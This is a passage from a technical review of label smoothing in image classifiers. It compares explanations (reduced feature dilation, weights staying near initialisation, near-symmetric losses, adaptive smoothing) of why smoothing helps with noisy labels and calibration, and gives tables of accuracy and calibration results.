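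The theory assumes the straight line. Fitting a wrong label lowers the training loss on that image but forces the correctly labelled images to spread, which raises their loss. The best solution balances these effects. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, for two classes and low enough noise, this solution has less dilation with smoothed targets than with hard ones, provided that the smoothing is strong enough compared with the weight decay. This is probably because hard targets drive the scores further apart. Failing to fit a wrong label then raises the loss more, while spreading the correctly labelled images raises it only a little.

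The proof doesn't explain why the line is straight or why both kinds of target fall on the same one. It also doesn't account for memorisation of correctly labelled images, which Nguyen and colleagues name as a limitation.

They also trained two standard networks, ResNet-18 and VGG13, on four image collections with all ten classes. They used clean data to choose a smoothing rate between 0.01 and 0.25. Smoothing gave higher average accuracy in all 24 comparisons with label noise, but in only five of the eight without it. Many of the differences were smaller than the variation between the three runs. The table shows the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and the copying prediction, which is calculated from the network's accuracy of 78.5% on clean labels.

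| Labels replaced by a random class | Hard targets | Smoothed targets | Copying prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78.5% | 78.9% | |
| 10% | 70.9% | 71.8% | 71.6% |
| 20% | 61.4% | 63.7% | 64.8% |
| 30% | 52.5% | 55.3% | 57.9% |

With 20% and 30% noise, both networks did worse than they would have if they had only copied the label errors, and smoothing recovered about half or more of the shortfall. The smoothed network may therefore have gained accuracy by making fewer ordinary mistakes on top of the copied ones, which less dilation would cause, rather than by copying fewer errors.

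Nguyen and colleagues mention a seemingly contradictory result from the same year. Zhou and colleagues found that sufficiently large networks trained to convergence on clean labels reached almost the same accuracy with hard and smoothed targets. Nguyen's group attributes the difference between the two results to label noise and to the network's limited capacity, without which memorisation would not reduce accuracy.

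### Very strong smoothing

Lu and colleagues got their highest accuracies at smoothing rates of 0.8 to 0.9, where the target for the labelled class is only 0.28 to 0.19. To fit these targets, the scores need to differ by at most about 1.3 at the lower rate and 0.75 at the higher, so small changes to the weights can be enough.

Lu and colleagues propose that this produces the benefit by keeping the weights close to their random starting values. They tracked the weights of a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise. Ordinary weight decay quickly shrank the overall size of the weights. With s = 0.9, the size hardly changed, and the weights moved about as far from their starting values as they did under an explicit penalty on that distance. Increasing s to 0.95 and 0.99 reduced the movement further.

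This conflicts with shrinkage as Lukasik and colleagues describe it, at least for strong smoothing. A network can have large weights and still give every class a similar score. The penalty acts on the scores, and its effect on the weights depends on the network and where training starts.

Staying near the starting point should help because memorising individual labels takes many specific adjustments, but the theorem offered in support doesn't show this. It treats a very wide network trained with squared error as a kernel method, in which each output is a weighted combination of the training targets. Smoothing multiplies the hard-target outputs by 1 − s and adds the same amount to the output for every class, so the predicted class doesn't change. If the initial outputs are zero, this holds at every step of training, so smoothing doesn't act as early stopping either.

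By contrast, the distance penalty in the same theorem stops the kernel method from fitting each label exactly, which makes it average over similar images. Lu and colleagues also give an upper bound on the error rate with smoothing, but the bound contains a factor of 1/(1 − s), which makes it ten times as large at s = 0.9 as without smoothing. Their experiments nevertheless show higher accuracy at s = 0.9, for both squared error and cross-entropy, so the cause must be something that the wide-network approximation omits. One possible cause is that the features of a real network change during training, and change less when the targets are nearly uniform.

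### A nearly symmetric loss

*An Exploration into why Output Regularization Mitigates Label Noise* (Shoham, Avidor and Israel, 2021) looks at the loss function instead of the weights. A loss is symmetric if its values for all M possible labels add up to a constant, as they do for the losses of Hu and Ma. Symmetric noise then leaves the best classifier unchanged. Cross-entropy isn't symmetric, but it comes close when the outputs are nearly uniform. The table gives cross-entropy's total over ten classes when the network favours one class and splits the remaining probability evenly among the others.

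| Probability of the favoured class | Matching smoothing rate | Sum of the ten losses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 81.9 |
| 0.91 | 0.1 | 41.5 |
| 0.55 | 0.5 | 27.6 |
| 0.19 | 0.9 | 23.3 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 23.0 |

The total hardly changes between s = 0.9 and s = 1, because the cross-entropy is almost linear in the scores when they are nearly equal, and the slopes for the ten labels cancel. The optimum moves into this region of nearly equal scores as the penalty coefficient goes to infinity, which for smoothing means that s approaches 1.

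A straight-line loss has no minimum, so the penalty still matters when it is added to one. When the scores are nearly equal, the penalty is approximately quadratic, and adding it to the straight-line loss gives approximately squared error. Shoham and colleagues prove that symmetric noise doesn't change the predictions of the best squared-error model, provided that the type of model allows all its outputs to be multiplied by any positive constant. In that case, the noise only shrinks the outputs.

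Their main theorem requires the penalty to have a single minimum at zero. The smoothing penalty doesn't, because adding the same number to all the scores leaves it unchanged. They sketch a remedy, fixing one score at zero, but give no full proof for smoothing and no experiments. The argument also concerns the expected loss over all the labels an image might have received, so it describes how noise affects a network that averages over those labels. A flexible network could still fit each wrong label under a symmetric loss.

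The result from Priebe and colleagues shows that the predictions of a sufficiently flexible averaging network are safe from label noise even without smoothing. Symmetry matters for a network that averages but is too limited to match the true probabilities everywhere. Such a network has to accept larger errors on some images to reduce errors on others, and noise can distort this tradeoff.

### Conflicts between the explanations

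*ε-Softmax* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) approaches symmetry by making the network's outputs almost certain instead of almost uniform. The method adds a number m to the highest probability and then divides all the probabilities by m + 1. With m = 9, a confidence of 0.6 becomes 0.96. If every output were exactly 1 for one class and 0 for the others, a bounded loss would have the same total over all labels whatever the prediction. When the prediction matches the label, the method also reduces the push on the scores, in this example to about 6% of its usual strength. Wang and colleagues compare this effect to a soft form of early stopping.

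Lu and colleagues give a similar argument for negative smoothing, which also raised accuracy in their tests. Both lower and higher confidence can therefore accompany better accuracy, so "less overconfidence" can't be the whole explanation. Symmetry at both ends might explain why moderate smoothing did worst in the MNIST runs. But the high-confidence theorems require nearly identical outputs to have nearly identical loss totals, and plain cross-entropy doesn't meet that condition. Outputs that assign 0.001 to each wrong class hardly differ from outputs that assign 0.000001, yet their loss totals are 62 and 124.

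Yamasaki and Tanaka (2023), in *Label Smoothing is Robustification against Model Misspecification*, separate two effects that the other accounts mix together. Smoothing changes the loss function and also squeezes the network's scores. They remove the squeezing by smoothing the network's output in the same way as the target before comparing the two. With s = 0.1 and ten classes, an output of q becomes 0.9q + 0.01. This equals the target of 0.91 when q = 1, so training no longer limits the network's confidence.

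For two classes, they prove that this modified loss uses data less efficiently than ordinary cross-entropy if the model can represent the true probabilities, but is more robust if it can't. As s approaches 1, the modified loss becomes squared error, which agrees with the analysis by Shoham and colleagues. In their neural-network experiments, ordinary smoothing did worse than the modified version at both classification and estimating probabilities. They conclude that the squeezing does harm and that any benefit comes from the changed loss, which contradicts the view that smoothing helps by shrinking the scores.

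The accounts also differ on whether tight clusters are good. Nguyen and colleagues associate tighter clusters of test images with higher accuracy. Guo and colleagues found that, with clean labels, smoothing produced tighter clusters and lower test error, but they attribute the improvement to the more regular spacing of the classes and regard very tight clusters as a sign of overfitting. Smoothing encourages even spacing because the smoothed loss is lowest only when all the incorrect classes get equal probabilities. With hard targets, the loss does not depend on how probability is divided among those classes.

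The studies may disagree partly because they cover different smoothing rates. The evidence for less dilation comes from rates of 0.25 or lower, while the claims of near-symmetry and very small weight changes apply to rates close to 1. The mislabelled CIFAR-100 images are the most direct evidence that smoothing reduces memorisation, but they don't show which mechanism is responsible. A study could train networks at several rates and measure in each one the share of wrong labels fitted, the spread of the test features and the distance the weights moved.

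### Better confidence and better classification

Temperature scaling can lower a network's test loss without changing any of its predictions, so a fall in test loss doesn't show that the network classifies better. For a copying network, temperature scaling has exactly the same effect as the best smoothing.

Suppose that the network has trained on hard targets until its confidence is c. It gives c to one class and (1 − c)/(M − 1) to each other class, so the logarithms of these probabilities differ by ln(c(M − 1)/(1 − c)). Smoothing at p = a would produce a difference of ln(a(M − 1)/(1 − a)). Temperature scaling therefore has to multiply the log-probabilities by

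ln(a(M − 1)/(1 − a)) / ln(c(M − 1)/(1 − c)).

With a = 0.8, c = 0.999 and ten classes, this constant is 3.58/9.10, or 0.39. Applying it changes the confidence to 0.8 and the probability of each other class to 0.022. A network trained with p = 0.8 has the same outputs, so either method lowers the loss from 1.82 to 0.94 and leaves accuracy at 80%. The optimal smoothing derived by Chen and colleagues thus has the same effect as setting c = a after training.

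In practice, the experimenter chooses the constant that minimises the loss on held-out images. If those images also have noisy labels, the resulting confidence needs the same correction as a smoothing weight tuned on noisy labels.

Scaling each network's temperature separately before comparing them removes most of the difference in confidence. For example, suppose smoothing also raises the copying network's accuracy from 80% to 82%. At the best confidence, the loss is 0.94 with 80% accuracy and 0.87 with 82%. Of the total fall from 1.82 to 0.87, only 0.07 comes from better classification, and scaling alone could have provided the other 0.88.

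Guo and colleagues made such a comparison for calibration, using clean labels and a smoothing rate of 0.05. They trained residual networks for 800 epochs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10, another collection of photographs in ten classes. The table gives the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Hard targets | Hard targets, scaled | Smoothing | Smoothing, scaled |
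|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.1 | 1.4 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 5.6 | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| STL-10 | 10.5 | 1.3 | 12.5 | 2.1 |

Smoothing alone improved calibration on two of the three datasets and made the network underconfident on STL-10. After scaling, the hard-target networks were better calibrated than the smoothed ones on all three. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the tight clusters, which place a misclassified test image close to the centre of the wrong class, so the network is as confident about it as about a typical member of that class. Scaling by a single constant can't lower the confidence of wrong predictions without also lowering that of right ones.

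If the same happens with noisy labels, smoothing a network could leave it with a higher loss than scaling would. The copying formula can't show this difference because it assumes equal confidence in right and wrong predictions. But these calibration figures are not test losses, and smoothing had the lower error rate in the same experiments.

Recent work still treats smoothing mainly as a way to improve calibration. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) recommends it for language models, which often become less well calibrated when fine-tuned on examples of desired answers. The paper analyses smoothing as a soft constraint that pulls the scores together, and argues that it helps the model learn more varied features. *probly* (2026), a software library for measuring uncertainty, includes smoothing in its benchmark at a fixed rate of 0.1. The copying formula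 implies that, with ten classes, this rate suits a network with 91% accuracy and would leave a much less accurate one overconfident.

The same benchmark includes label relaxation, which *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) groups with smoothing as a remedy for label noise and poor calibration. Relaxation sets a range instead of a single target. With a parameter of 0.1, any output that gives the labelled class at least 0.9 has zero loss, and the loss on other outputs grows with their distance from that range. Relaxation therefore doesn't push the network towards full confidence, and it doesn't lower the confidence of a network that is already at 0.97. In the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, relaxation produced a different relationship between memorisation and dilation from the one that hard and smoothed targets share.

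### Smoothing adapted to each example

A single smoothing rate softens the labels of clear and doubtful photographs equally. Suppose half the training images come from a source with perfect labels and half from one with a clean rate of 0.6, so that a = 0.8 overall. A copying network with ten classes has a loss of 0.94 at the best single weight. If new images divide in the same way, using p = 1 for the reliable half and p = 0.6 for the rest would lower the loss to 0.78. Accuracy would still be 80%, so in this limit even the ideal weight for each source improves only the confidence.

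It is hard to tell which labels are doubtful. Ko and colleagues set the smoothing rate for each image to 1 minus the probability that the network currently assigns to its label. If a frog is labelled "cat" and the network assigns "cat" a probability of 0.1, the rate is 0.9 and the label has little influence. A correctly labelled frog with a probability of 0.95 gets a rate of 0.05. This works only if the network learns the correct labels first. Once it has memorised a wrong label, the rate for that image falls and the label regains its influence. Ko and colleagues therefore average the probabilities over the course of training, which also evens out fluctuations.

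The full method, ALASCA, adds small extra classifiers to the network's intermediate layers and applies the smoothing there. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 87.0% to 92.2% with 20% symmetric noise, from 78.2% to 88.0% with 50% and from 53.8% to 70.3% with 80%. These gains aren't due to adaptive smoothing alone, because the method also combines the extra classifiers' predictions, and ensembles by themselves reduce copying. In a separate comparison, smoothing the extra classifiers worked better than smoothing the main one.

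Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Learning Induces Adaptive Label Smoothing*, obtain a similar effect without choosing any rates. Variational learning trains a distribution over the network's weights instead of one fixed set, so each step uses the average gradient over many slightly different networks. For logistic regression with two classes, labelled 0 and 1, they prove that this is equivalent to training one network with each label shifted by

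σ(f) − average of σ(f + e).

Here f is the network's score, σ converts it to a probability, and e is the random variation in the score. If f = 2 and e has a variance of 1, σ(f) is 0.881 and the average of σ(f + e) is 0.845, so the shift is 0.036. A label of 0, the opposite of the network's prediction, becomes 0.036. A label of 1 becomes 1.036, which is slightly negative smoothing. The shift softens labels that differ from the network's prediction and strengthens those that match it. It is zero at f = 0, largest a little above and below 0, and small when the predicted probability is close to 0 or 1. It also grows as the score varies more, and on MNIST the oddly written digits had the largest shifts.

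For neural networks the equivalence is only approximate. Yang and colleagues compared IVON, a variational algorithm, with ordinary smoothing at several rates. IVON was more accurate on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Clothing1M. It beat the best smoothing rate by 9.1 points on CIFAR-100 when 20% of the labels were changed to the next class in the list.

IVON's lead was even larger on CIFAR-10 when each class had a different error rate, but that result is harder to interpret. In the two noisiest settings, with average error rates of about 68% and 78%, the smoothed networks reached only about 10% accuracy, which is no better than guessing. Ordinary training in the experiments by Ko and colleagues reached 53.8% with 80% symmetric noise, so the smoothed networks may have failed to train for some reason other than the amount of noise. IVON also used a different learning-rate schedule, and it adds random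 variation to the features as well as the labels. It did about as well as carefully tuned sharpness-aware minimisation, which seeks weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly, so the label shifts may not be the main reason for IVON's advantage.
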